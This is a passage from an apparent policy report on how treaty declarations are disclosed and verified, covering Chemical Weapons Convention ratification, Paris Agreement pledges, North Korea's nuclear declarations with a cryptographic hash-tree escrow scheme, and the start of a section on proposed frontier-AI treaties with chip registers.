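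Jesse Helms, who had tried to amend the INF Treaty, became chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1995. In September 1996 the committee recommended approving the Chemical Weapons Convention with 7 conditions and 11 declarations. Supporters withdrew the convention from the floor a day later because they doubted they had the necessary two-thirds majority.

When the Convention returned to the Senate in April 1997, Helms and other opponents wanted a condition that would have barred the United States from completing ratification until Russia had ratified and the two countries had resolved their disputes over the Wyoming data. The Senate voted to remove this condition, then approved the Convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, five days before it entered into force. Russia ratified it that November.

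Opponents also complained about secrecy. In *The chemical weapons coverup*, Waller recalled that William Cohen, by then Clinton's defence secretary, had as a senator attacked the administration for classifying an entire report on Russian military actions. Waller thought the same criticism applied to the campaign for the Convention. The memorandum's promise of confidentiality probably helped persuade both governments to share their data, but it made the secrecy problem worse because senators could not openly debate the figures they doubted.

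Mirzayanov himself favoured prompt approval of the Convention. A statement reproduced by FAS rejected the argument that the bilateral destruction agreement was enough. That agreement covered most, but not all, of Russia's stockpile and provided only for routine inspections, while the Convention required Russia to destroy everything and allowed challenge inspections. He was right that rejecting the treaty would not have made the Russian data more complete. But supporters may have expected too much from challenge inspections, because no state requested one in the Convention's first 25 years.

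The Senate required the president to report every year on other countries' compliance. The 2020 report discussed the 2018 poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. It concluded that the attack "indicates Russia retains an undeclared chemical weapons program", according to The Washington Times (2020). Russia denies responsibility. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) notes that the State Department's annual reports have continued to raise concerns about Russian compliance.

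### Why matching figures were not enough

Disclosing data in two rounds makes some lies harder to sustain. A state that declares a false total in the first round has to produce site inventories that add up to it in the second, and inspectors can compare those inventories with what they find. Allowing inspections also shows some willingness to cooperate, because the state gives a rival information about its depots.

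Inspecting declared sites cannot establish that a declaration is complete. Suppose a state declares ten storage sites, one of them falsely, and inspectors choose five at random. They have an even chance of visiting the false one, and would be certain to visit it if they inspected all ten. Even then, they would learn nothing about an eleventh site that the state had left out. A challenge inspection could find that site, but only if someone knew where to send the inspectors.

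Bernauer reports that by November 1989 the United States had reduced its estimate of the Soviet stockpile almost to the declared figure. This close match could have been misleading, because a small amount of Novichok would not have noticeably changed a total of about 50,000 tons, although it mattered far more than its weight suggests.

The memorandum required each side to disclose more than tonnage. In Phase I, each had to name every type of chemical weapon it possessed, which gave American officials a Soviet list to compare with Mirzayanov's article. In Phase II, each had to disclose the laboratories and test sites where a new agent was most likely to appear. By the time the two governments exchanged the Phase II information, the Convention's lists of chemicals had been final for almost two years.

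## The Paris Agreement, 2013–2016: national pledges published before the treaty

Before the Paris climate conference of December 2015, while the treaty was still in draft, governments each published what they proposed to do about their greenhouse gas emissions. The Soviet Union and the United States, by contrast, had shown their chemical weapons data to each other and kept it from almost everyone else. Governments chose their own climate pledges, and no international body judged the pledges individually. Nearly every country took part, but the pledges together fell far short of the goal the same governments had endorsed.

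The talks took place under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty with 195 parties by 2013. Its 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for industrial countries and former communist states. Governments sought a broader agreement at Copenhagen in 2009 but reached only a political accord. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–23 November 2013* (2013), more than 80 countries filed targets or planned actions under the accord in 2010, after the conference. Several large emitters had announced their main figures shortly before Copenhagen, which left little time to compare them.

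### "Commitments" become "contributions"

At Warsaw in November 2013, governments decided to ask for pledges before the treaty. The draft decision of 22 November, UNFCCC's *Implementation of all the elements of decision 1/CP.17* (2013), invited every party to prepare "intended nationally determined commitments". The version adopted the next day, UNFCCC's *Further advancing the Durban Platform*, replaced "commitments" with "contributions" and added that the invitation did not prejudge the contributions' legal nature. China, India and other developing countries had objected to "commitments" because it seemed to give them the same obligations as rich countries.

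An intended contribution was therefore a pledge that a government chose for itself, could still change, and had not agreed to treat as binding. Governments were to submit theirs "well in advance" of Paris, or by the end of March 2015 if they were "ready to do so" (the draft had said "in a position to do so"). *COP 19 Warsaw*, by the American climate policy institute C2ES, calls this timeline loose.

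### Two targets prepared in private

On 12 November 2014, President Obama and President Xi announced their countries' targets together in Beijing. The United States intended to cut its emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended to reach peak carbon dioxide emissions around 2030 and to get about a fifth of its energy from non-fossil sources by then.

Officials had prepared the announcement in confidence for months, so each government could see the other's figure before publishing its own, as trade negotiators do when they exchange conditional offers in private. Neither target formally depended on the other, and it is unclear whether either government raised its figure during the talks. But opponents of climate policy in both countries had argued for years that the other country would do nothing, and the announcement weakened that argument. It also gave smaller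 emitters less reason to wait for the two largest.

### Why Lima left out a review

Governments met again in Lima that December to decide what information should accompany the pledges and whether anyone should assess them before Paris. Many industrial and developing countries wanted an international process to judge whether each pledge was a fair share and whether the total was enough. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, a group that included China and India, had argued in Warsaw that any such assessment should apply only to industrial countries. Reviewing every country in the same way would have removed part of the distinction between industrial and developing countries that the UNFCCC had made since 1992.

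Governments also disagreed about what a pledge should contain. Third World Network, a research and advocacy group that follows developing countries' positions, lists the scope of the pledges and their review among the main disputes at Lima, along with the lack of any financial contribution after 2020. Developing countries wanted pledges to cover financial help as well as emissions. A review of emissions alone would have covered poor countries' pledges but left out the money rich countries promised.

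Governments also did not share a measure of fairness that reviewers could have applied. Different measures would favor different countries, such as those with low emissions per person or those that had already made large cuts. Governments that had cleared their pledges with ministries and industries at home also had little wish to be told by foreigners to pledge more.

The decision, printed in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twentieth session*, made even the supporting information optional. A submission "may include, as appropriate" a base year, the sectors it covered, its assumptions, and an explanation of why the government considered its pledge fair and ambitious. tralac's *UN climate meet clinches decision, Paris deal up for negotiation* reports that the text no longer included options for more detailed information. The UNFCCC's secretariat would publish the pledges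 online and, by 1 November 2015, estimate their combined effect.

Publication let outsiders do some of the review that governments had refused. During 2015, research groups rated countries' pledges and compared their combined effect to date with the goal of keeping warming below 2 °C. The ratings were unofficial, and no government had to respond to them.

### What the pledges added up to

Only a few parties, including the EU and the United States, met the March date. By 20 July, 46 countries had submitted pledges, 28 of them through the EU, according to the Centre for Climate Change Economics and Policy's *Tracking intended nationally determined contributions* (2015). The secretariat would count only pledges received by 1 October, and about 100 more parties submitted theirs in the ten weeks before that deadline.

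UNFCCC's *Synthesis report on the aggregate effect of the intended nationally determined contributions*, dated 30 October 2015, covered 119 submissions from 147 parties, which had produced 86 per cent of global emissions in 2010. By April 2016 the count had risen to 161 submissions from 189 parties, according to UNFCCC's *Aggregate effect of the intended nationally determined contributions*.

The secretariat estimated that if governments kept all these promises, global emissions in 2030 would be equivalent to 56.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That was 3.6 billion tonnes less than under earlier policies, but 15.1 billion more than on the cheapest paths to staying below 2 °C. By these central estimates, the pledges would close about a fifth of the gap. The estimated reduction ranged from zero to 7.5 billion tonnes, and the remaining gap from 11.1 to 21.7 billion.

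Part of the uncertainty came from the form of the pledges. Half the submissions promised a cut below "business as usual", meaning the emissions a country expected without new measures. Only a few parties gave values for the assumptions behind their forecasts, such as economic growth. Suppose a country privately expects to emit 100 million tonnes in 2030 and promises to stay 20 per cent below business as usual. If it publishes its real forecast, it must cut emissions to 80 million tonnes. If it publishes a forecast of 125 million instead, it can keep its promise without new measures. Governments had inflated their farm tariffs in the Uruguay Round for much the same reason.

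Conditions attached to the pledges made the total harder to estimate. Between 70 and 90 per cent of submissions depended for their full effect on financial support, access to carbon markets, other parties' efforts or similar conditions. Some gave one target that the country would pursue regardless and a higher one that it would pursue with help. In fewer than 10 per cent of submissions, governments reserved the right to revise the pledge once they had seen the treaty.

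Every party explained why it considered its own pledge fair and ambitious. The secretariat had no mandate to examine individual pledges, so it could report a large collective shortfall but not say which countries were responsible. Its report also came out only a month before the Paris conference opened, which left governments little time to get a higher target approved at home. Negotiators mostly responded by providing for later pledges. In their Paris decision they noted the shortfall with concern, and the treaty required parties to submit a new contribution every five years, each meant to go further than the last. A statement reproduced in Climate Action Network South Asia's *Synthesis Report on the Aggregate Effect of the Intended Nationally Determined Contributions* had already described the first pledges as "a floor".

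### How a pledge joined the treaty

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015. The accompanying decision required each party to submit its first official contribution by the time it ratified. An intended contribution that a party had already published automatically counted as its first official one unless the government chose to replace it, so a country could join without negotiating or redrafting its target. The contribution, no longer labelled "intended", was recorded in a public registry kept by the secretariat rather than in the treaty text.

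Article 4 of the agreement requires each party to prepare, communicate and maintain contributions "that it intends to achieve", and to pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving them. Parties must also report on their progress, but they have no legal duty to reach their targets. A country breaks the treaty if it files no contribution, but not if it adopts policies in good faith and still misses its target.

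The United States needed this arrangement. When the Senate approved the UNFCCC in 1992, its Foreign Relations Committee said that a later agreement on binding emission targets would also need the Senate's consent. In 1997, senators voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set new limits for industrial countries but not for developing ones, and President Clinton never asked them to approve the Kyoto Protocol. President Obama had no realistic chance of getting 67 votes. His lawyers concluded that he could accept the Paris Agreement on his own authority because its binding duties were mostly procedural and existing American law allowed him to carry them out. Republican senators disputed this.

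On the last day in Paris, a single word nearly derailed the plan. The final draft said that developed countries "shall" continue to lead by undertaking economy-wide emission targets, where earlier drafts had said "should". American officials told the French hosts that they could not accept "shall". The secretariat read out the change back to "should" as a technical correction, and the conference adopted the text minutes later. As with the AI convention's rules on private companies, other governments knew about the American constraint and worded the treaty to accommodate it.

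### Pledges and contributions in the laboratory

The Paris Agreement also provided for the review that governments had avoided in Lima. Experts would examine each party's reports, and other parties could question it about its progress. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested whether such scrutiny changes what people promise and what they then do.

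They divided 195 students at the University of Magdeburg into 39 groups of five. Each player received 5 black chips worth €0.10 each, 15 red chips worth €1 each, and a separate fund, which was €19 for most groups. Players could keep their chips or contribute them to the group. Each contributed chip returned €0.05 to every player. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every player lost €20, which represented a climate catastrophe. Each chip above 50 reduced the chance of this loss by two percentage points, to zero at 100.

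The black chips alone could not prevent the loss, because a group had only 25 of them. Once a group had contributed more than 50 chips, each additional red chip returned an expected €0.45 to each player, or €2.25 to the group, so contributing it benefited the group but not the player who gave up €1. Each player ended with €24 if everyone contributed everything and €14.50 if nobody contributed.

Players first proposed a group target, and the median proposal became the target. Each then pledged an amount and contributed chips in two stages. The targets and pledges were not binding, and everyone could see every figure after each stage. In three of the four versions of the game, players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). The grades did not affect anyone's payoff.

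| Version | When players gave grades | Change in proposed target, in chips | Average grade | Lowest and highest group contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No review** | Never | – | – | 35 and 78 |
| **Early review** | After pledges | +12.9 | 2.1 | 54 and 85 |
| **Midway review** | Between the two stages of contributions | +5.9, not statistically significant | 3.3 | 30 and 92 |
| **Late review** | After all contributions | +13.1 | 3.6 | 25 and 95 |

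Review led players to promise more. They proposed an average target of about 79 chips without review and about 92 with an early or late review. Pledges also rose, mainly because players with a higher group target pledged more. The effect on contributions was much weaker. Neither early nor midway review increased them by a statistically significant amount. Late review raised contributions by 19 per cent, from about 58 chips to 69, and reduced the average chance of catastrophe from 84 to 62 per cent, but a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in nine even if late review had no effect.

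The grades show why early review is easy to satisfy. When players had only pledges to judge, they gave better grades to those who pledged more. After seeing the contributions, they gave worse grades to those who had pledged a lot, many of whom had contributed less than they promised. All the groups with high contributions had made high pledges, but so had some groups that then contributed little.

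In theory this kind of review is "cheap talk", as Barrett (2015) said when presenting the project. Fearon's model gives the same reason to doubt free announcements, and the results mostly support that doubt. They also suggest that governments lost little by refusing a review in Lima, since early review raised the players' promises more than their contributions. But with only nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. No group with early review fell below 54 chips, while every other version had at least one group at 35 or lower. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation*, likewise found that pledge and review failed to improve cooperation but thought it could act as a safeguard.

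Neither result shows that publishing pledges is useless. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment saw one another's pledges in every version, so it measured the effect of grading pledges, not of disclosing them. They also knew exactly what everyone had contributed, in the same units. Governments comparing a cut from 1990 levels with a cut below business as usual had much less information.

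### Wide participation or existing plans

Supporters of early publication can point to how many countries took part and how quickly. Only 61 parties had put forward quantified targets for the period before 2020, whereas 127 included one in their intended contributions. On 22 April 2016, the first day the agreement was open for signature, 175 parties signed it. To enter into force, it needed ratification by at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of global emissions. It took effect on 4 November, less than 11 months after its adoption, whereas the Kyoto Protocol had taken more than seven years.

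Publishing the pledges first probably helped to speed up ratification. A government that had already chosen a target, consulted its industries and announced the result had done much of the work that usually delays ratification. According to the UNFCCC secretariat, between 70 and 90 per cent of submissions described national consultations, which included parliamentary hearings and expert working groups. But governments also hurried to bring the agreement into force before the American election of November 2016, because Donald Trump had promised to cancel it. A party could not give notice of withdrawal until three years after entry into force, and the notice took effect a year later.

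The less favourable reading is that so many countries joined because the pledges required little of them. All parties told the secretariat that they had drawn on existing policies or processes, and many submissions had direct support in existing law or policy. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018) gives a theoretical reason to expect weak pledges. In its model, each party sets its own contribution, and all parties must then accept the whole set. To avoid a rejection, each party gives some weight to the others' interests, but the weights differ from one pledge to the next and the total is inefficient. In laboratory experiments, players have nevertheless done better under such rules than without them, perhaps because they could test their partners' willingness before anything took effect. Unlike those players, governments in Paris had no vote on one another's pledges.

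The evidence suggests that existing plans explain much of what governments pledged, but that the invitation to pledge also prompted some of them to make new plans. In between 40 and 70 per cent of submissions, governments described new laws or policies prompted by preparing the pledge. The secretariat thought that many countries had gained an incentive to start climate policies they did not have. Publishing the pledges did not lead governments to raise their offers in response to one another. They had little time to do so before Paris, and no one had asked them to.

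### Missed targets and an American exit

The United States missed the 2025 target in its first pledge. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that American emissions in 2024 were only about a fifth below their 2005 level and that they rose again in 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions were roughly flat in both years, so they may peak well before 2030. An early peak would suggest that China had promised less than it could do.

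The world emitted the equivalent of 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, the UN Environment Programme estimated. In 2015 the secretariat had expected 52.0 to 56.9 billion tonnes in 2025 if governments kept their pledges. The two figures use somewhat different accounting, but comparing them provides no evidence that countries did better than they promised. The longer-term outlook has improved. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected 2.8 °C of warming this century under current policies, compared with 3 to 3.5 °C at the time of Paris. Cheaper solar panels and batteries account for a good part of that improvement, and it is hard to say how much the pledges contributed.

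Governments have also become less punctual about submitting pledges, one of the few things the agreement legally requires. Pledges for 2035 were due on 10 February 2025, and about 95 per cent of parties missed the deadline. By the annual climate conference that November, a little over 110 had submitted one.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined the following February. In December 2024, a month before leaving office, Biden's administration submitted a new pledge to cut emissions by 61–66 per cent from 2005 levels by 2035. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect on 27 January 2026.

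Obama joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, so his successors could leave and rejoin without one. A Senate vote might not have prevented withdrawal, since American presidents have withdrawn from treaties the Senate approved. On 7 January 2026, Trump also ordered the United States to leave the UNFCCC, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin the UNFCCC without a new Senate vote. If a vote were needed, the United States could not return to the Paris Agreement without it, because only parties to the UNFCCC can join the agreement.

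## North Korea's nuclear declaration, and how to seal a declaration before revealing it

Unlike a climate pledge, a list of a country's nuclear sites would help another country attack it. Since 1992, North Korea has disputed how much of its nuclear programme it must declare and who may check the declaration. To get around part of this problem, three researchers proposed in 2019 that a state fix the contents of a complete declaration at the outset, then reveal it one entry at a time.

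### Plutonium that did not match its waste

North Korea joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 1985, but its agreement to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May it gave the agency an initial report on its nuclear material. North Korean officials said they had separated plutonium from the fuel of their reactor at Yongbyon only once, in 1990. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) put the declared amount at about 100 grams, too little for even a crude bomb.

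Samples from the separation plant contradicted this account. One form of plutonium decays into americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows roughly how long ago someone purified the plutonium. The results indicated that North Korea had purified plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The mix of plutonium isotopes in the waste also differed from the mix in the declared product, although both supposedly came from the same fuel rods. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, told the UN Security Council in April 1993 that the plutonium and the waste were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). He could not say whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

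North Korea replied that waste from an experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's account of how it ran the reactor could explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the measurements from inside the plant's glove boxes.

Waste is much harder to hide than plutonium, because producing each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite photographs supplied to the IAEA showed two probable waste sites near the plant. North Korea had covered one with earth and planted trees on it. IAEA officials had visited the other in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building with military equipment inside. Older photographs showed that the building had a lower storey, which was now underground.

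The agency asked to take samples at both sites. North Korea refused, saying that they were military and that the agency was relying on intelligence from a third party. In February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, which the agency had never before sought at an undeclared site. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. In a statement reproduced in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), it said that accepting the inspection would begin "the full exposure of all our military installations". It predicted that the United States would demand access to one site today and another tomorrow. On 1 April the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement.

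North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June. In spring 1994 it unloaded the reactor so quickly that inspectors lost the chance to work out the fuel's history. That October, it reached an agreement with the United States to freeze its plutonium facilities under IAEA monitoring. Under the agreement, North Korea did not have to satisfy the agency about its past nuclear activities until it was due to receive the main nuclear parts for a new power plant.

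The freeze lasted until December 2002, two months after the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. Setting the data dispute aside had therefore produced eight years of restraint at Yongbyon, whereas the Vienna troop talks, where NATO insisted until 1985 on agreeing the figures first, did not lead to any restraint. But the IAEA never verified North Korea's 1992 declaration, according to its *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002).

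### A declaration without rules for checking it

North Korea made its next declaration during talks with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. In October 2007 it promised "a complete and correct declaration of all its nuclear programs" and agreed to disable its plutonium facilities. In return, it would receive energy aid, and the United States would take it off the list of state sponsors of terrorism. 38 North's *Lessons from the Unhappy History of Verification in North Korea* (2018) points out that the agreement did not mention verification, which the parties left to a later phase.

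North Korea delivered its nuclear declaration on 26 June 2008, having already handed over about 18,000 pages of operating records. It declared about 37 kilograms of plutonium according to Arms Control Today's *North Korea Hedges on Nuclear Sampling*, or 38 by another account. American intelligence officials believed it had 40 to 50. The declaration gave no details of nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *US braces for tough verification of NKorea's nuclear dossier* (2008). In a side agreement with Washington, North Korea committed to disclose its enrichment activities and its help for a Syrian reactor (38 North, *For North Korea, Verifying Requires Reconciling* (2018)).

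The dispute then moved to how to check the figures. In July the United States proposed ["full access upon request to any site, facility or location"], which North Korea rejected as too intrusive. The United States said it would not remove North Korea from its terrorism list until the two sides had agreed on verification. North Korea replied that it had delivered the declaration and Washington had broken its promise, and it stopped disabling Yongbyon on 14 August, according to Crail's *Verification Dispute Stalls NK Nuclear Talks*.

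An American delegation negotiated a compromise in Pyongyang in October. Inspectors could visit every declared site, but undeclared ones only "based on mutual consent", according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-North Korea Understandings on Verification* (2008). The department also announced an agreement on scientific sampling, the method that had exposed the false declaration of 1992. The United States took North Korea off its terrorism list. American officials later said the North Koreans had accepted sampling only orally. In December North Korea refused to put it in writing, and the talks ended in stalemate. Arms Control Today's *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling* quotes Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, as saying the two sides had agreed on about 80 per cent of the verification protocol. North Korea left the talks the following April.

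North Korea had the better argument about the text, since the 2007 agreement did not require it to accept verification rules at that stage. 38 North blames pressure from South Korea and Japan for Washington's insistence on them. But American negotiators also had good reason to insist, because the declared figure was at the low end of their estimates and North Korea had misreported its plutonium before. They also had few rewards left to offer once the United States had taken North Korea off its terrorism list. Scheduling a declaration without specifying how it will be checked makes this kind of dispute more likely.

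### A list of sites or a list of targets

President Trump and Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, met in Singapore in June 2018, and American officials again asked for a declaration. By then North Korea had tested nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, and members of the Trump administration had talked about a preventive strike. Arms Control Today's *U.S., North Korea at Odds Over Talks* suggested that Pyongyang might see an early declaration as "handing over a targeting list". That phrase is the analysts' own, and the closest official North Korean statement of the same fear is its 1993 complaint about exposing its military installations.

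Secretary of State Mike Pompeo asked Kim for a list of sites and weapons in October 2018. Kim refused, reportedly saying that without trust the United States would not believe even a partial list. This comes from Sputnik's *Kim Refuses to Provide Lists of Nuclear Sites to US* (2018), which relied on a Japanese newspaper's unnamed sources. Kim wanted a declaration ending the Korean War first. In November Vice President Mike Pence said the United States would not require the list before a second summit (Carnegie Endowment, 2018). That summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, broke down mainly over how much sanctions relief North Korea should get for closing facilities at Yongbyon.

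The objection about targets is serious for a country with a small arsenal, which could lose most of its ability to retaliate in one attack. It is weaker for places like Yongbyon, which foreign satellites have photographed for decades, and for mobile missiles, which can leave a declared base overnight. The objection may also be a pretext. A government that wanted to hide a weapons plant would raise the same objection as one that feared an attack, and its counterparts could not tell which it was.

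### Fixing a declaration without showing it

In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), Philippe, Glaser and Felten in effect try to separate the two motives by removing the danger from the first step. North Korea would write a full declaration and commit to its contents, possibly before negotiations began, but keep the document. The Soviet Union and the United States also exchanged chemical weapons data in steps, but neither government had to fix the details of its second set when it handed over the first.

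The method depends on a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short code. The same document always gives the same code, and changing one character changes the code completely. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the document or find two documents with the same code. A state that publishes the code makes a hash commitment, because it can't alter the document later without producing a code that doesn't match.

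A hash alone would not keep a short entry secret. Suppose an entry records only the number of missiles at a known base, and that number must be between 0 and 200. An analyst could hash all 201 possible entries and see which hash matched. The state therefore adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it. If this number has 256 bits, there are 2²⁵⁶ possibilities for every missile count, far too many to try.

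Inspectors supply a second random number for the state to include in the entry. The state could not have known this number in advance, so its presence proves that the state sealed the entry after receiving the number and did not reuse an old file.

Each entry can also have layers. The first might give a site's coordinates, type and status, along with a hash of a second layer that lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium there. The state could open the first layer when talks reached that site and the second just before an inspection. The second layer needs its own random number, since otherwise anyone could guess small quantities of warheads and check the guesses against the hash.

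### One published code for the whole list

If the state hashed the whole declaration at once, it would have to reveal all of it to prove any part. Philippe and colleagues instead arrange the entries in a hash tree. Take a declaration with four sites, whose entries have the hashes *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄. The state combines these in pairs and hashes each pair:

*P* = hash(*h*₁, *h*₂) and *Q* = hash(*h*₃, *h*₄).

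It then hashes *P* and *Q* together to get a single code, the root, which is all it publishes.

To open the fourth entry, the state gives the inspector the entry, its random number, *h*₃ and *P*. The inspector hashes the entry with its random number to get *h*₄, combines *h*₃ with *h*₄ to get *Q*, and combines *P* with *Q* to get the root. If the result matches the published root, the original declaration contained this exact entry. The inspector learns nothing about the other three sites, because their entries can't be worked out from *h*₃ and *P*.

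Doubling the number of entries adds only one level to the tree. To open one of 1,024 (2¹⁰) entries, the state has to supply ten further hashes, which take up 320 bytes at 256 bits each.

The version designed for North Korea has an entry for every point on a grid laid over the country, whether or not there is a site there. Philippe and colleagues space the points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, about 1.15 miles from north to south and 0.89 miles from east to west, which gives 151,200 points. A point's position on the grid, written as 18 binary digits, determines its place in the tree, so opening an entry takes 18 further hashes. They expected North Korea to declare 100 to 200 sites, and nearly all the other entries would record no site.

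The empty entries let North Korea prove what it declared about any location. It can't seal two different answers for the same place, and the size of the tree does not reveal how many sites the country has.

Philippe and colleagues imagine using the declaration during a freeze, in which North Korea would stop making weapons material, seal an inventory of every site and promise not to move anything between sites. Satellites would monitor for movement. Inspectors would visit sites as North Korea unsealed their entries, and could attach tags to the weapons they counted. North Korea could update the declaration at set intervals, signing each new commitment and including a hash of the previous one so that it could not later change earlier versions.

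The Soviet Union weakened the CFE Treaty by moving weapons before the count. Sealing a declaration early in the talks could also help with this problem. Moscow could have sealed its inventory in 1989 without revealing it, and the final treaty could have used those figures. This would have fixed the date of the count, but past holdings would have been just as hard to check.

The method suits any sensitive inventory, including one of AI chips. Philippe and colleagues mention American and Russian warheads and the locations of polluting plants.

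### How many entries to check

Inspectors can test a long declaration by opening a random sample of its entries. Suppose 5 per cent of entries are false and an inspection always exposes a false one. Each check then has a 95 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 45 checks all find nothing is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10 per cent, so inspectors have about a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one false entry.

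Random checks work much less well for short lists and rare lies. The figures below assume that inspectors never pick the same entry twice:

| Entries declared | False entries | Random checks needed for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 51 | 45 |
| 100 | 5 | 37 |
| 100 | 1 | 90 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 922 |

A country with 100 sites would have to open more than a third of them to give inspectors this much confidence that at most a few entries were false. To detect a lie about a single site with the same confidence, inspectors would have to visit almost all of them. This makes the method poorly suited to nuclear weapons, because one hidden store could matter more than all the accurate entries.

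Inspections do not always expose a false entry either. The officials who visited the building at Yongbyon in September 1992 were on a storey above the one they needed to see. If inspectors recognised a false entry only half the time, they would need about 90 checks of the longer list instead of 45.

Inspectors who picked grid points at random would almost always find an empty field, since only about one point in a thousand would have a site. To sample real sites, they would need a second sealed list of only those sites, and North Korea would have to reveal roughly how many there were.

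The 90 per cent figure also depends on who chooses which entries to open. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that random selection would give the United States more confidence, but that North Korea might prefer to set the order itself, starting with sites that are already known or less sensitive. It could then open 45 accurate entries and leave the false ones until last, and the figure would no longer apply. As a compromise, North Korea could divide its sites into groups by sensitivity and let inspectors draw at random from one group at a time. Inspectors would then have good evidence about the group they had sampled but very little about the groups still sealed.

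UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) describes a case where random selection exposes less sensitive information. A state could promise to limit its deployed silo-based missiles, seal a declaration of which silos were empty, and use a publicly available random number to choose which silos to show to satellites. Neither the state nor its rivals could influence the choice. Silos are large, fixed and mostly well known, so opening an entry would reveal little, whereas North Korea's most sensitive sites are valuable because other countries may not know about them.

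### Omissions, opened entries and refusals

A code made from an incomplete list, or from a blank page, looks just like one made from an honest declaration. Philippe and colleagues therefore claim too much for the first step when they write that North Korean diplomats could arrive with the code "on a piece of paper" and satisfy the American demand for a comprehensive declaration. On Fearon's account of costless announcements, American negotiators would learn very little from the code until North Korea began to open entries that it had not chosen itself.

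Sealing a declaration prevents later editing but does not prove that it is complete. The researchers propose combining it with challenge inspections. If the United States suspected a site, it would give North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea would open enough of that entry to show whether it had declared anything there. If it had, both countries would wait for a later inspection. If it had not, inspectors would visit to confirm that nothing forbidden was going on. The researchers argue that North Korea would have an interest in sealing a complete list from the beginning, because this process might expose an omission.

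The argument holds as long as North Korea believes that the United States might find the hidden site and that it would then have to let inspectors in. In 1993 the agency had found two suspected sites and had a legal right to ask for access, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty instead of letting inspectors in. The compromise of October 2008 gave North Korea a veto over visits to undeclared sites. In both cases, a sealed declaration would have made the dispute more precise by forcing North Korea to say whether each site was on its list, but it would not have given inspectors access.

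Questions about particular sites would also reveal information from both countries. By asking, the United States would show what its satellites and agents had noticed. North Korea would confirm a suspicion each time it proved that a site was on the list, so an adversary who asked enough questions could assemble the list of targets that sealing the declaration was meant to keep secret. The two countries would probably have to agree on a limit to the number of questions.

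An opened entry also stays revealed if the talks fail. The researchers reply that North Korea would lose secrecy only for the sites it had revealed, and could slow down or stop if the United States did not make the concessions it had promised. This limits the loss at each step. But North Korea would probably reveal its most sensitive sites last, when it had the fewest secret sites left to protect it if the talks collapsed.

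Philippe and colleagues do not directly discuss what should happen if a state refuses to open an entry. Under the step-by-step process they describe, the other side could withhold its next concession, as the United States did with the terrorism list in 2008. A refusal would be easier to interpret than it was then. If inspectors chose an entry at random under agreed rules, North Korea could no longer justify refusing to open it by saying that nobody had asked for this at the present stage. It might still have an honest reason to refuse, such as a new threat of attack.

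A state that broke the hash function could find two declarations with the same hash and choose later which one to reveal. With a 256-bit hash, this would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, but researchers have found faster methods for older functions. For one of these, SHA-1, they produced two different PDF files with the same hash. Philippe and colleagues would let each side nominate a function and combine the two, so that the seal would hold as long as either function remained secure. If doubts arose later, the state could seal the declaration again with newer functions.

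*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies this idea with American and Russian families of hash functions. It adds zero-knowledge proofs, which let a state show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. For example, a state could prove that its sealed inventory listed no more warheads than a treaty allowed. The other state would learn this before seeing any of the figures, but only inspectors could confirm that the figures matched the actual stockpile.

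## Proposed agreements on frontier AI: what would be declared, and when

Two governments would have to agree on what an inventory of AI chips should contain before they could seal it. Researchers have made proposals since at least 2024, but they have written mostly about what states would declare once a treaty was in force, and much less about what states should disclose while negotiating it.

### A draft treaty with a chip register

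The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote 15 articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a level that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded by mid-2025.

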